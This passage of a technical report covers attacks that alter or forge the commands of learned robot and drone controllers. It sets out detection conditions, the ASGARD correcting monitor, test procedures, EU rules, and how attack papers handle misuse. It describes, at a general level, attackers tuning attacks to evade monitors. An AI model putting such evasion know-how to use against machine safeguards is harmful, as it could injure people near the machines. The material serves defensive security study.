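$$\Phi_{\min} = \min_{x,u}\left|\sum_{x'}\bigl(p(x')-\hat p(x')\bigr)\bigl(r(x,u,x')+\gamma V(x')\bigr)\right|$$

The main theorem states that the detector can guarantee, with high probability and after enough observations, to catch the attack without false alarms if and only if

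$$\Phi_{\min} > 2(1+\gamma)\bar\epsilon$$

The attacker's errors about the machine must distort the expected reward by more than twice the largest average distortion that the controller's own errors could cause.

For example, suppose a command leads to an outcome worth 10 with 80% probability and to one worth 5 otherwise, counting the immediate reward and the discounted later ones. The outcomes are worth 9 on average. An attacker who believes the chances are 70% and 30% will forge outcomes worth 8.5 on average, a drift of 0.5. With $\gamma = 0.4$ and $\bar\epsilon = 0.1$, the drift has to exceed 0.28, so this pair of state and command meets the condition. If $\bar\epsilon$ were 0.2, the drift would have to exceed 0.56 and the guarantee would fail. Every pair has to meet the condition, because $\Phi_{\min}$ is the smallest drift.

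If the attacker's model is perfect, $\Phi_{\min}$ is zero and the forged states are statistically identical to real ones, so no test of those states alone can reveal the attack. $\Phi_{\min}$ can also be zero when the attacker's model is wrong. If both outcomes in the example were worth 5, the attacker could forge them in any proportion without changing the average reward. This detector would not be guaranteed to detect the forgery, but one that counted how often each outcome occurred might.

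If the attacker interferes in only a fraction $\nu$ of the steps, the condition becomes $\nu\,\Phi_{\min} > 2(1+\gamma)\bar\epsilon$. In the example, an attacker active a quarter of the time would reduce the effective drift from 0.5 to 0.125, below the required 0.28.

Rani and Franceschetti also show that the controller's learning time must grow in proportion to the attacker's. An attacker who watches four times as long makes errors about half as large, so the controller needs four times as much experience to halve its own. They claim this limit holds for any detection algorithm, but their proof relies on the condition for their own detector, so the general claim is less convincing.

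The required learning time also grows with $(1+\gamma)^2/(1-\gamma)^3$. This factor is about 9 at $\gamma = 0.4$, the value in their simulation, and about 4 billion at 0.999, the value Ferede and colleagues used for their racing drone. The factor doesn't give the number of flights needed, but it suggests that the method could need an impractical amount of experience on a real machine.

The simulation was a random walk over 11 positions with three commands. In 1,000 trials for each combination of learning times, the boundary between likely and unlikely detection was a straight line, as the theory predicts. The method has not yet been extended to continuous states or neural networks. The limit applies only when the attacker forges the feedback, because the monitor still receives genuine measurements if the attacker alters commands but leaves the sensors alone.

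### Correcting the command without an alarm

Salehi and Pattabiraman built ASGARD to protect a quadcopter's policy against altered commands. A small neural network, which they call the monitor, sits between the policy and the motors. It receives every command and, without a separate detection step, outputs its estimate of the policy's original command.

Training has two phases. In the first, a "teacher" has information that no real drone would have: which command the simulated attacker is altering, by how much and for how long.

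1. An encoder combines this information with the drone's position, orientation and speeds, and compresses it all into a summary of 15 numbers.
2. The policy learns by RL to fly from the summary.
3. A predictor estimates the state the drone should reach next if nobody alters the command. It trains on unattacked motion, so its prediction reflects the intended command.
4. The teacher's monitor receives the summary, the possibly altered command and the expected next state. It learns to output the original command, from a mixture of attacked and normal steps.

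The second phase trains a "student" that can work on a real drone. Its encoder receives only the last 80 steps of flight history, including the commands the drone carried out, and learns to produce the same summary as the teacher's encoder. A student monitor learns to make the same corrections as the teacher's monitor. The student uses the teacher's policy unchanged.

In flight, the student's encoder summarises the recent history, the policy computes a command $a_t$, and the attacker may change it to $a'_t$. The monitor then sends the motors

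$$\tilde a_t = M(l_t,\; a'_t,\; \hat s_{t+1})$$

where $l_t$ is the summary and $\hat s_{t+1}$ the expected next state. Suppose the policy commands a roll of 0.2 and the attacker changes it to 1.0. The history and the expected state both fit a gentle roll, so a well-trained monitor should output something close to 0.2.

Salehi and Pattabiraman compared ASGARD with an RL controller that had no special protection and with ARMOR, an earlier defence (Dash, Chan and colleagues, 2025). ARMOR also trains a student from a better-informed teacher, but it sends the policy's commands directly to the motors.

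| Altered command | Plain RL: missions completed | ARMOR: missions completed | ASGARD: missions completed | ASGARD: crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 18% | 25% | 95% | 0% |
| Roll | 19% | 23% | 94% | 0% |
| Thrust | 61% | 68% | 97% | 0% |
| Gain | 64% | 85% | 94% | 0% |
| Average for one command | 40.5% | about 50% | 95% | 0% |
| All four together | 0% | 0% | 67% | 10% |

The attack on all four commands used smaller changes than most of the attacks on a single command. It altered each command by at most 1, compared with up to 5 for thrust alone and 15 for gain alone. The 67% figure therefore doesn't show how well ASGARD would handle large changes to all four commands at once.

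ASGARD did less well against attacks it had not trained on. The researchers trained both defences on one kind of altered command and tested them on the other three:

| Trained on | Tested on | ASGARD: completed | ASGARD: crashes | ARMOR: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | Roll | 80% | 12% | 18% |
| Pitch | Thrust | 60% | 6% | 50% |
| Pitch | Gain | 91% | 5% | 80% |
| Gain | Pitch | 44% | 10% | 16% |
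| Gain | Roll | 81% | 18% | 14% |
| Gain | Thrust | 96% | 0% | 64% |

The 44% result is far better than ARMOR's 16%, but too low for any operator to rely on. A designer can train on all four commands, so the practical concern is an attack that changes them in a pattern nobody anticipated. When the change grew gradually, ASGARD completed every mission and ARMOR crashed every time, but Salehi and Pattabiraman report that test only for roll.

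ARMOR is also not a natural comparison, because Dash and colleagues designed it for false sensor readings and assumed that attackers could not compromise the actuators or the onboard software. Against false sensor readings, it completed 88% of simulated missions on average, with no crashes. The ASGARD study retrained ARMOR on altered commands, but ARMOR has no way to change a command after the policy has produced it. A designer would learn more about how much the monitor adds from a comparison with the training methods of Tessler, Tan, Lee and their colleagues, which target altered commands.

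### What ASGARD takes for granted

All the ASGARD results come from one simulated quadcopter. On a real one, the monitor could mistake the effects of vibration, ageing motors or gusts for tampering and wrongly change a good command. ASGARD earned about as much reward as the plain controller in training without attacks, but this is reassuring only about simulated flight. Tests on hardware are feasible. *Secure Safety Filter* (2025) reports that a defence against false sensor data restored safety on a real quadcopter under attacks that an ordinary safety filter had failed to handle.

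The assumptions about memory are harder to accept. Read-only memory can protect ASGARD's networks, but not the summary, the expected state or the corrected command, because these change at every step. An attacker who can overwrite the policy's command may be able to overwrite these as well. Like a safety filter, the monitor cannot protect a command from changes made after its check.

Some processors have a protected area that ordinary software can't write to. *CyFence* (Longari, Pozone and colleagues, 2025) uses one to check the output of a car's anti-lock brake controller. The protected area holds the controller's inputs and settings, a check on the output, and the response to a failed check. The controller stays outside because a large protected program is harder to verify and every update to it gives attackers another way in. Longari and colleagues add that this is particularly true of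 controllers based on machine learning.

That advice is awkward to apply to ASGARD, because its encoder, predictor and monitor would all need protection. A simpler design may also be possible. The policy computes its command from the summary alone, so a protected copy of the policy could recompute the command from a protected summary and ignore the altered one. This design would need no learned correction, but Salehi and Pattabiraman don't test it.

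### Stopping, landing, handing over or correcting

*UAV-SEAD* (2026) notes that an autonomous system must identify a fault, not just detect it, to respond appropriately. A drone with a bad GPS signal can rely on its other sensors, but that won't help if someone is altering its motor commands. The right response also depends on whether the machine has a safe state and can reach it without using the compromised commands.

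| Machine | Safe state | Sensible response | What the response needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot or robot dog | Standing or lying still | Stop | A power switch outside the attacker's reach |
| Drone | On clear ground | Correct the commands, then land | Working motor commands |
| Car | Stopped away from traffic | Slow down in lane, then hand over or park | Separate control of brakes and steering |
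| Process plant | Usually a controlled shutdown | Hand over to operators | Manual controls and genuine readings |
| Tokamak | None that it can reach instantly | Switch to a backup controller | A separate path to the magnets |

Stopping is the best choice when standing still is safe. In the tests by Parameshwaran and colleagues, the robot arm slowed smoothly to a halt, using its joint sensors because the camera images were false. Two of the 30 stops came before the attack began, which would interrupt work but hurt nobody. A person could still walk into the stationary arm, and the researchers leave the problem of people who keep moving to future work.

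A forced landing is riskier. Suppose the drone that is attacked once in 10,000 hours injures someone in half of attacks if it does nothing, and in one of every 100 forced landings. With one false alarm per 1,000 hours, landing at every alarm would mean eleven landings per attack and about 0.11 injuries, compared with 0.5 if the drone ignored every alarm. The two options would cause equal numbers of injuries at about 49 false landings per attack, or one every 200 hours. At 18 false alarms an hour, the forced landings would injure far more people than the attacks would.

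Handing control to a person works only if that person has time to act. The robot arm's monitor took a median of 1.23 seconds to detect a replay. In that time, the swerving car from the ranking of deployments would move about 2.3 metres, so an alarm with the same delay would probably come too late for the driver.

Correcting altered commands suits machines that can't safely stop, but it requires control over some part of the machine that the attacker doesn't control. Mahmood, Ali and Akhtar (2026), in *Path Invariance of a Quadrotor System under Cyber Attacks with Theoretical Guarantees*, designed a controller that keeps a quadcopter on its path when an attacker fully controls one rotor, by adjusting the other three. They prove that it works under their assumptions and demonstrate it in simulation. The controller requires a measurement of the hijacked rotor's thrust at every moment, so it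 depends on a fast and accurate monitor. They also assume that nobody can attack the other three rotors.

The response can also come too late or give the attacker another opportunity. *Robust Recovery and Control of Cyber-physical Discrete Event Systems under Actuator Attacks* (2025) defines a machine as recoverable only if it can get from its state when the attack is detected to a protected state without passing through any state in which the attacker could interfere again. A drone does not meet this condition if it responds to an alarm by sending a landing command through the same corrupted channel.

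If a machine stops whenever its monitor detects an altered command, an attacker who can trigger false alarms can halt a production line or ground a fleet without altering any commands. Correcting commands instead avoids this problem but can hide an attack from the operator, who has no reason to investigate when a drone completes its mission. A monitor that corrects commands should therefore record each original and corrected command where the attacker can't erase them, and notify the operator when the corrections become large or persistent.

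## Testing a deployment and meeting the rules

A machine with a well-trained policy, a filter and a monitor can still fail against an attack that nobody tested. A reviewer therefore needs evidence about the whole machine, and from January 2027 European law will require some of it. One such machine is a warehouse robot that a learned policy drives among people. Its control computer runs a speed filter and a monitor, and a separate relay can cut power to the wheels.

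### An order of work

Testing starts with a written statement of the attacker's assumed access. For this robot, the statement might say that an attacker can change any command on the control computer but can't reach the relay. Somebody should check this against the wiring. If the relay receives commands over the same network as the wheels, the statement is false and every later result is much less useful.

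The testers should then test each safeguard with the others switched off, and afterwards test all of them together. The separate tests show which safeguard the machine depends on, and the joint test reveals conflicts. Suppose the monitor predicts the robot's motion from the policy's command. Its prediction will be wrong whenever the filter slows the robot near a person, so two safeguards that work well alone may produce constant false alarms together. The testers should also run each attack with every safeguard off, because an attack that does no harm even then is too weak to test the safeguards.

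Testers should raise the attack budget until the machine fails, because a test that stops earlier doesn't show how much margin is left. Suppose a robot avoids a dummy in every run when the attacker can add 0.3 m/s to the robot's speed, but hits it in 40% of runs at 0.4 m/s. A wet floor or a worn brake could use up the margin between 0.3 and 0.4 m/s. If a fixed limit in the motor drive stops an attacker from adding more than 0.1 m/s, the failure at 0.4 m/s matters much less.

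Training the same design again from a different random seed can produce a vulnerable policy, as happened with two of the five robots that Lee and colleagues fine-tuned under attack. If one policy in five is vulnerable, five training runs have a 33% chance of producing no vulnerable policy, and even 14 runs have a 4% chance. The owner will install one particular policy, so that policy needs its own tests, as does any retrained replacement. Learned attackers also need to be trained from several seeds.

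The next tests should assume an attacker who knows the defence. The testers should know everything about it, including the filter's rule and the monitor's threshold, except secrets that the operator can change, such as cryptographic keys. They should then search for the attack that does the most harm before the monitor raises an alarm. A safeguard that works only while its design stays secret will probably fail once someone buys a robot and takes it apart.

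Simulation can cover thousands of attacks, but the last tests have to use the real machine, on a tether or in a cage, with a power cut that doesn't depend on the software under test. They should begin at low speed, because a 35 kg robot moving at 0.25 m/s has only about 1 joule of kinetic energy. Repeating a few of the worst simulated attacks is enough to check the simulator. If the real robot fails at half the attack budget the simulator predicted, the simulated results were too optimistic.

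The reviewer then documents the remaining risk by recording the attacker's assumed access, the attacks tried, the attack budget at which the machine failed, the worst results and anything left untested. The record should name the person who accepts that risk and list the changes, such as new weights or a new site, that require another test.

### Why one average score misleads

Suppose two drone controllers each fly 100 simulated missions against each of four attacks:

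| Altered command | Controller A: completed | Controller A: crashed | Controller B: completed | Controller B: crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 98 | 0 | 85 | 0 |
| Roll | 98 | 0 | 84 | 0 |
| Thrust | 97 | 0 | 86 | 0 |
| Gain | 67 | 30 | 85 | 0 |
| **Average** | **90** | **7.5** | **85** | **0** |

Controller A completes more missions on average, but an attacker can choose to alter the gain every time and crash it in 30 missions out of 100. Controller B's failures were all missed waypoints. For a drone that flies over people, B is the better choice. A reviewer should look at the worst row and count crashes separately from other failed missions.

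A test without any crashes still leaves room for doubt. Suppose 95 of 100 simulated missions succeed and the other five end without a crash. If the true chance of a crash is $p$, the chance of seeing none in 100 independent missions is $(1-p)^{100}$. This falls to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 0.03$$

After 100 missions without a crash, the chance of a crash could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. This follows from the rule of three, which puts the upper limit at about $3/n$ after $n$ trials without a failure. Showing that the crash rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 missions without a crash, or about 4,700 missions if one ends in a crash.

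The 3% figure also applies only to the kinds of attack in the sample. Suppose one attack pattern in 1,000 always crashes the drone. A test of 100 patterns picked at random would miss it about 90% of the time and record no crashes. An attacker who found that pattern could use it on every flight.

### What the law and standards require

The main rules stood as follows in December 2026:

| Rule | Status | Does it cover altered commands? | Evidence it demands |
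|---|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Yes, if they could cause danger | Risk assessment, protection of critical software and data, logs |
| EU AI Act | AI requirements for machinery due by 2 August 2028 | Not directly for machinery | None yet for AI in machinery |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties in force, product rules from December 2027 | Yes, if they result from a security flaw | Reports of exploited flaws, and later proof of secure design |
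| IEC 62443 | Published standards | Covers the routes to the commands | Secure development process and technical controls |
| ISO 10218:2025 | Published standard | Partly, for industrial robots | Reliable safety functions and a cybersecurity risk assessment |

Cars, aircraft and medical devices have their own laws.

### The Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation is the most direct of these rules. Where the risks call for it, control systems must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that could create a hazard. This applies to altered commands whether a neural network or an engineer's formula computed them. Manufacturers must also protect safety-critical software and data against accidental and deliberate corruption. The machine must collect evidence of any intervention in its software, and a log of interventions and new versions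 of safety software must cover the five years after each upload.

The regulation sets no attack budget and no pass mark, so a manufacturer has to judge which attacks are foreseeable. Attacks that exploit missing logins surely are, after the flaws researchers found in 2026. A manufacturer could argue that an optimised attack on a policy is not foreseeable, because there appears to be no public case outside research. But the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises that manufacturers must assess risks even before official standards exist, and must consider the state of science and technology to avoid liability. The state of science and technology arguably includes published attacks on RL controllers.

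An outside body must assess machine learning that ensures a safety function and has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A policy that only moves a robot's legs doesn't ensure a safety function, and a policy whose weights stay fixed after training may not count as self-evolving. Most of the RL controllers in this report therefore probably don't need this assessment, even though altering their commands could injure someone.

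Self-evolving machines that work with some autonomy must also stay within their defined task and movement space. Their software-based safety systems must record data about safety decisions and keep it for a year, but only so that national authorities can check compliance, which may not help a worker after an accident. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a forklift's AI braking system fails to recognise a person, and the driver has no record that would show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault.

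### Safety components under the AI Act

The AI Act's strictest product rules apply to high-risk systems. An AI system in a product is high-risk if it is a safety component and the law on that product requires an outside assessment. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems that serve only automation or performance don't qualify unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

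A forklift's emergency brake meets the definition because of its purpose. A policy that steers the forklift is there for automation, but it also meets the definition, because a steering failure could crush someone. Even so, the policy is high-risk only if the Machinery Regulation requires an outside assessment, which it probably doesn't for ordinary steering.

The Omnibus also removed machinery from the AI Act's directly applicable high-risk rules. It has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act to show compliance.

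Ståhl and Romani object that this leaves workers' protection uncertain, because standards can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee. They also warn that narrowing "safety component" any further could exclude AI-supported braking. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* disagrees: "The protection is not dropped, it is relocated." The dates favour the second view, since the AI Act's high-risk rules for other products also start on 2 August 2028. Ståhl and Romani's objection becomes much stronger if the Commission misses its deadline. The dispute matters less for altered commands, because the rule about malicious attempts applies from January 2027 regardless.

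### Reporting exploited flaws

The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, which include most robots that connect to a network. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, and NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* gives December 2027 as the start of the full product rules. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* guidance sets out the reporting deadlines. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited flaw must send an early warning within 24 hours, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The same early deadlines apply to severe security incidents, but the final report is due within a month. Manufacturers report through a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and described in its *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*.

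The reporting deadline runs from when the manufacturer becomes aware of the problem. If everyone takes a crash for a mechanical fault, nobody reports it, so reporting depends on the machine's logs being good enough to reveal an attack. Tests by researchers on their own robots, such as those on the Unitree G1, probably don't count as active exploitation and wouldn't trigger the deadline by themselves.

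It is also unclear whether a policy that fails after a small change to its commands has a flaw in the legal sense. The lack of a login, which let the intruder in, is clearly such a flaw, and a manufacturer could add the missing login, file its report and leave the fragile policy unchanged.

### Standards for tampering and security

A harmonised standard is one that the Commission has listed in support of a law. A manufacturer that follows the standard may presume that its machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers. IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption* reports that the planned standard on this subject, EN 50742, was in its final vote in October 2026. IBF sells compliance software, so it has an interest in making the rules seem demanding, but the draft is public.

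CENELEC's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft from Europe's electrical standards body, assumes that nobody can predict how likely an attempted attack is, so it assesses a weakness by its effect on the machine's safety functions. That is a sensible starting point and matches the case for ranking deployments by harm before considering access. Manufacturers analyse threats and give each safety function a security level, from 0 for a completely isolated machine to 3 for one very likely to be attacked.

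The draft covers a machine's connections to external services but not the services themselves. It would therefore exclude the Unitree cloud service that gave robots' keys to any customer. The draft also sets no functional-safety requirements for control systems, so it doesn't specify how well a controller must cope once somebody has altered its commands.

Manufacturers can instead follow IEC 62443, a series of security standards for industrial control systems. EN 50742 refers to three of its parts, which cover secure development, whole systems and individual components. Passing an assessment against these parts is good evidence about logins, updates and network design, but a robot could pass without anyone testing how it responds to altered commands.

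The Commission wanted new standards on corruption and self-evolving machines by 20 January 2026, but IBF Solutions' *New Machinery Regulation* reports that the standards bodies didn't finish all of them by then. The first list of standards under the new regulation should appear before the end of 2026. Some older standards may be listed with restrictions that leave out the requirements on corruption and control systems. A manufacturer could then follow a listed standard and still have to prove separately that the machine resists tampering.

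### Industrial robots, in Europe and the United States

ISO 10218:2025 requires safety functions for industrial robots, many of which limit the harm from a bad command, whatever its source. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* lists an emergency stop, a protective stop and a reduced-speed function that keeps the robot at or below 0.25 m/s. The last two have a default reliability of "performance level d", which corresponds to less than one dangerous failure per million hours from accidental faults and doesn't account for sabotage.

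According to ANSI, the American standards institute, the standard covers cybersecurity only "to the extent that it applies to industrial robot safety". An engineer writing in ELE Times welcomed the new requirement for a cybersecurity risk assessment but wanted more emphasis on IEC 62443. ISO's *Robotics* (2025) also excludes airborne, military, medical and consumer robots, and service robots in places open to the public, so it doesn't cover a delivery drone, an army's robot dog or a humanoid in someone's home.

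The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) listed the standard under the old Machinery Directive in September 2026. That list expires on 20 January 2027, so the standard needs a new listing to support compliance with the Machinery Regulation.

The United States has no equivalent of the Machinery Regulation. Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* reported in 2025 that work was under way to adopt the new ISO 10218 as the American standard R15.06, which is voluntary unless a contract or regulator requires it. Federal workplace law requires employers to protect workers from recognised serious hazards, so more of the responsibility falls on the employer using the robot. An American buyer who wants a robot tested against altered commands should write the tests into the purchase contract, because the manufacturer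 may have no other duty to run them.

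## What attack papers say about misuse

People who test a machine against altered commands will probably take many of their attacks from published papers, which a saboteur can read too. Some researchers discuss this risk in their paper's broader-impact statement.

### A statement from 2020

Lee and colleagues included a statement on misuse in their 2020 paper on steering a robot to a place the attacker chooses, presented at a cyber-physical systems conference in 2021. They warn about RL systems that act physically, call malicious use clearly unethical, and hope that awareness of the attacks will spur the development of algorithms with "built-in safety mechanisms". They say security researchers, developers of RL algorithms and engineers in industry should benefit. Near the end, they accept that somebody could use the method maliciously, and hope that their discussion of adversarial training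 will discourage this.

That last hope seems doubtful, because a published defence deters attackers only if machine owners have adopted it. This attack also assumes that the attacker has a working copy of the controller, or a close substitute, to practise on, so the attacker can find out in advance whether the defence works. The defence only about halved the number of successful attacks, and Lee and colleagues write in their conclusion that it is "by no means a fully effective method".

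They also released their code, but they don't discuss that decision in the statement. They also leave out the two points that matter most for misuse, which appear only in the main text. An attacker doesn't need the controller's inputs, which they say "lowers the barrier of entry". They also predict that an attack trained against one policy would stop working well if the owner substantially retrained that policy. The statement would have told readers much more about the danger if it had weighed these points against each other.

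The statement ends with a remark that bias in the data is not a concern, because all the data came from simulation. This remark is odd in a paper about hijacking robots. Lee and colleagues probably wrote the statement with the 2020 NeurIPS template in mind. NeurIPS is one of the largest machine-learning conferences, and its template suggested bias in the data as one of four topics to cover.

### What the conferences ask for

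In 2020 NeurIPS began to require a broader-impact statement in every paper, which did not count towards the page limit. Authors had to discuss both good and bad consequences, though those with very theoretical work could write that this did not apply to them. Reviewers could refer a worrying paper to a group of ethics experts.

It was unclear how much a broader impact statement could affect whether NeurIPS accepted a paper. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) points out that NeurIPS told authors it would not reject a paper solely because of its statement, but that it might reject one on ethical grounds.

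The requirement lasted a year. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) reports that the organisers of NeurIPS 2021 replaced it with a checklist after concluding that authors wanted both more guidance and more flexibility. One item asked whether authors had discussed any potential negative effects on society. This discussion now counted towards the page limit. NeurIPS allowed an extra page to compensate, but authors could use it for anything, so discussing misuse took space that could have gone to results.

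Other conferences adopted similar rules. *Atomist or Holist?* (2022) reports that CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, adapted the NeurIPS ethics guidelines in 2022 and "strongly encourages" authors to discuss the consequences of their work in concrete terms.

The checklist is still compulsory at NeurIPS, and a separate statement is still optional. In its handbook for authors, NeurIPS (2026) sets out several further duties that bear on attack papers:

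- Authors should consider whether anyone could foreseeably use their technology to injure or kill people, including through misuse.
- If an application could open security holes or cause serious accidents, they should take concrete steps to recommend or build protection.
- If a paper exposes a vulnerability in a system, its authors should follow the disclosure procedures of the system's owner.
- They should give enough information for others to reproduce their results.

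NeurIPS can punish violations of its rules by withdrawing a paper, even after publication. It also refuses research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal. Its rules don't settle what to release with an attack paper, because the information that lets a reviewer reproduce an attack also helps somebody who wants to use it. To make results reproducible, NeurIPS accepts a description of the code in place of the code itself, so authors can withhold the attack program and still comply.

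ICML, another large machine-learning conference, has kept the separate impact statement. In 2025 it offered a stock sentence to authors who saw no consequences worth highlighting, so a paper could meet the requirement without discussing misuse.

Security researchers have more experience of publishing attacks, and their conferences tend to require more of authors. Since 2025, USENIX Security, a leading security conference, has required every paper to discuss its ethics. It also expects authors to share their code and data by default and to justify anything they withhold, which leaves a record of the decision.

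### What authors wrote when they had to

The 2020 requirement produced 1,898 statements in one year, which Ashurst and colleagues analysed by computer, checking only the shortest by hand. The average statement was 169 words long, or about seven sentences. Authors opted out in around 10% of papers, and the rate was highest for theory papers, at 25%.

Ashurst and colleagues counted synonyms to compare how much authors wrote about good and bad effects. Words for "positive" appeared 4.6 times in the average statement and words for "negative" 3.6 times. They call this a crude measure, and it probably understates the imbalance, because an author can describe a medical use as a benefit without any such word. The word "malicious" appeared 113 times, so at most 6% of the statements contained it. Other statements may have discussed misuse in different words.

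Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 of the statements closely, in random order, and stopped when new ones added little. Bias or fairness came up in 24% of them, robustness or reliability in 21% and privacy in 19%. Misuse by a malicious person was a recurring theme, but Nanayakkara and colleagues give no count for it. Some authors described only benefits, and a few said outright that their work could do no harm. Others described benefits at length and added a short caveat near the end. One RL paper, for instance, ended with the remark that people could apply any RL method, including the paper's own, to military activities. Lee and colleagues also admit near the end, in half a sentence, that their attack could be misused.

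Nanayakkara and colleagues also found the argument that a paper only improves an existing method and so gives a malicious person nothing new. Even if this is true of each paper in a series, it could mislead, because many small improvements can add up to a much stronger attack.

Only 24% of the statements indicated who might be responsible for preventing harm, such as companies, other researchers or governments.

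Both studies partly blame how NeurIPS set up the requirement. NeurIPS gave little guidance, and Ashurst and colleagues note that authors had few reasons to do more than the minimum. They cite a survey in which just under half of authors had spent less than an hour on their statement, and the vast majority less than two. The survey had only 50 respondents, so the exact shares are unreliable, but an hour or two fits the length of the statements. Some authors did far more. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-3, and some of that paper's authors had worked mainly on its ethical analysis.

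### Four attack papers compared

The table covers four papers, hand-picked from those whose attacks on RL controllers are described in earlier sections. None is from 2025, and three researchers worked on both papers by Lee and colleagues. The set is too small to show how common any of these practices is.

| Paper | Discusses misuse of its attack? | Tests a defence? | Releases code? | Tests real hardware? | Reports contacting a manufacturer? |
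|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, 2019 | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Lee and colleagues, 2020 | Yes, briefly | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Luo and colleagues, 2024 | No, only benefits | No | No link found | No | No |
| Fan and colleagues, 2026 | No | Yes | No link found | Yes | No |

In their 2019 paper, Lee and colleagues warn that failures of RL in industrial robots and self-driving vehicles could kill people, and they present their attacks as a way to find a machine's weak points. They don't discuss how anyone else might use the attacks. They leave a measure of detectability to future research, and they also propose adjusting the attack's budget so that the attack stays undetected. The measure would help a defender set an alarm, but it would be equally useful to an attacker trying to avoid detection.

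Luo and colleagues' section on broader impacts, in an appendix, is two sentences long. One summarises the paper, and in the other they say they believe the work will help research on robust RL. In a longer paragraph on limitations just above, they explain that the attack may perform slightly worse on complicated tasks and takes more effort if the attacker picks a target behaviour of low value. These are limitations only for an attacker. A reader who wants to stop the attack would learn more from two earlier defence studies that the paper cites, one by Tessler and colleagues and one by Tan and colleagues.

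Fan and colleagues tested defences most extensively, with six specially trained versions of their controllers. They include no statement about misuse of their own method, but they examine a related danger. Their attacker learns from recordings of safe behaviour, which researchers sometimes publish to help others train safe controllers. They therefore tested whether the owner of such recordings could protect them before release by adding noise or mixing in runs of random behaviour.

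On one drone task, contaminating the recordings usually weakened the attack but also made the recordings much less useful for learning the task. On another, it made the two smaller sizes of attack between 2.4 and 25 times as damaging, so an owner who spoiled the data this way could easily make matters worse. Fan and colleagues suggest that research on how the amount and variety of recordings affect an attack could guide future releases of such data, but they don't raise the same question about publishing their attack.

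None of the four papers reports contact with a manufacturer, but a disclosure rule written for flaws in a particular product gives the researchers nobody obvious to contact. Three of the papers describe attacks only on simulations. Fan and colleagues also attacked a commercially available robot, but they had trained its policy themselves, and most of their simulated targets were policies that other researchers had already released. The weakness in each case came from a widely used training method, so no single company could fix it. An attack on the learned policy in a robot on sale would give researchers a manufacturer to contact.

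The column on code also needs to be read with care. Luo and colleagues print their whole algorithm step by step, and Fan and colleagues list their network sizes and training settings. A competent programmer could probably rebuild either attack from the paper. Leaving out the code saves the researchers some work and slows a determined attacker, but it doesn't keep the method secret.

### Whether the statements change anything

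Neither study of the 2020 statements could show that writing one led researchers to change a method or hold back a release. Nanayakkara and colleagues say that too little time had passed to tell. The survey of 50 authors offers modest evidence of benefit. About eight of them (16%) had sought outside help with their statement, and some who supported the requirement valued the thinking it made them do.

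The two papers by Lee and colleagues allow a rough comparison of work from before and after the NeurIPS requirement. The 2019 paper has no discussion of misuse and no defence, while the 2020 paper has both. The defence should not be credited to the requirement, because several of the same researchers had already trained policies to resist the 2019 attack, in a study led by Tan. Lee and colleagues released their code in both years.

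The study led by Tan gives some support to the hope that publishing an attack leads to better protection. But attacks also lead to further attacks. Luo and colleagues list the 2020 attack among the alternatives to their own and point out that, unlike theirs, it can't change what a policy learns.

Critics object that authors write these statements after making the important decisions. Nanayakkara and colleagues found support for this in the statements, which mostly look back on finished work. The first year may have been unusual, because NeurIPS announced the requirement when many projects were already well advanced. The objection still seems right about most of the research, since authors have chosen the attack and run the experiments by the time a paper is nearly finished. It is less convincing about the release, because authors can still decide whether to publish the code and how much detail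 to print. A rule requiring them to justify those choices could therefore still have an effect.

Both studies may also have missed the cases where reflection had the greatest effect. They covered only papers that NeurIPS had accepted, and a researcher who abandoned an attack after thinking about its misuse would have left no statement to count. Interviews, which Nanayakkara and colleagues recommend, would be better for finding such people.

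## Deciding whether and how to publish an attack

Researchers who find a new way to alter a machine's commands must decide whom to tell, when, and in how much detail. The right answer depends on what they have found and how quickly anyone could protect the machines already in use.

### The arguments on each side

Defenders can't test a machine against an attack they have never heard of. Publication can also push a manufacturer to act when it has ignored private reports. If attackers already know about a weakness, keeping it secret mainly prevents the machine's owners from learning about it.

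However, a paper describing an attack saves attackers the work of discovering it, and published code saves them the work of programming it, so people with less skill can carry it out. Machines already in service may take months to fix, and some are never fixed, so people can be injured while the machines remain vulnerable.

Publishing an attack and withholding it can both lead to injuries, so the risk of injury alone doesn't settle whether to publish. An owner who never hears about a flaw, for example, may go on flying a drone over crowds. The permanence of bodily harm matters mainly for deciding when to publish. An attacker can use a published method at once, while a safeguard takes time to build and install, so the danger is greatest soon after publication. This is a good reason to delay publication but a weaker reason to keep the attack secret permanently.

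### Who gains from the knowledge

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out the factors that decide whether a publication helps attackers more than defenders. They leave the other benefits of open science out of their analysis, so a paper that helps attackers more could still be worth publishing.

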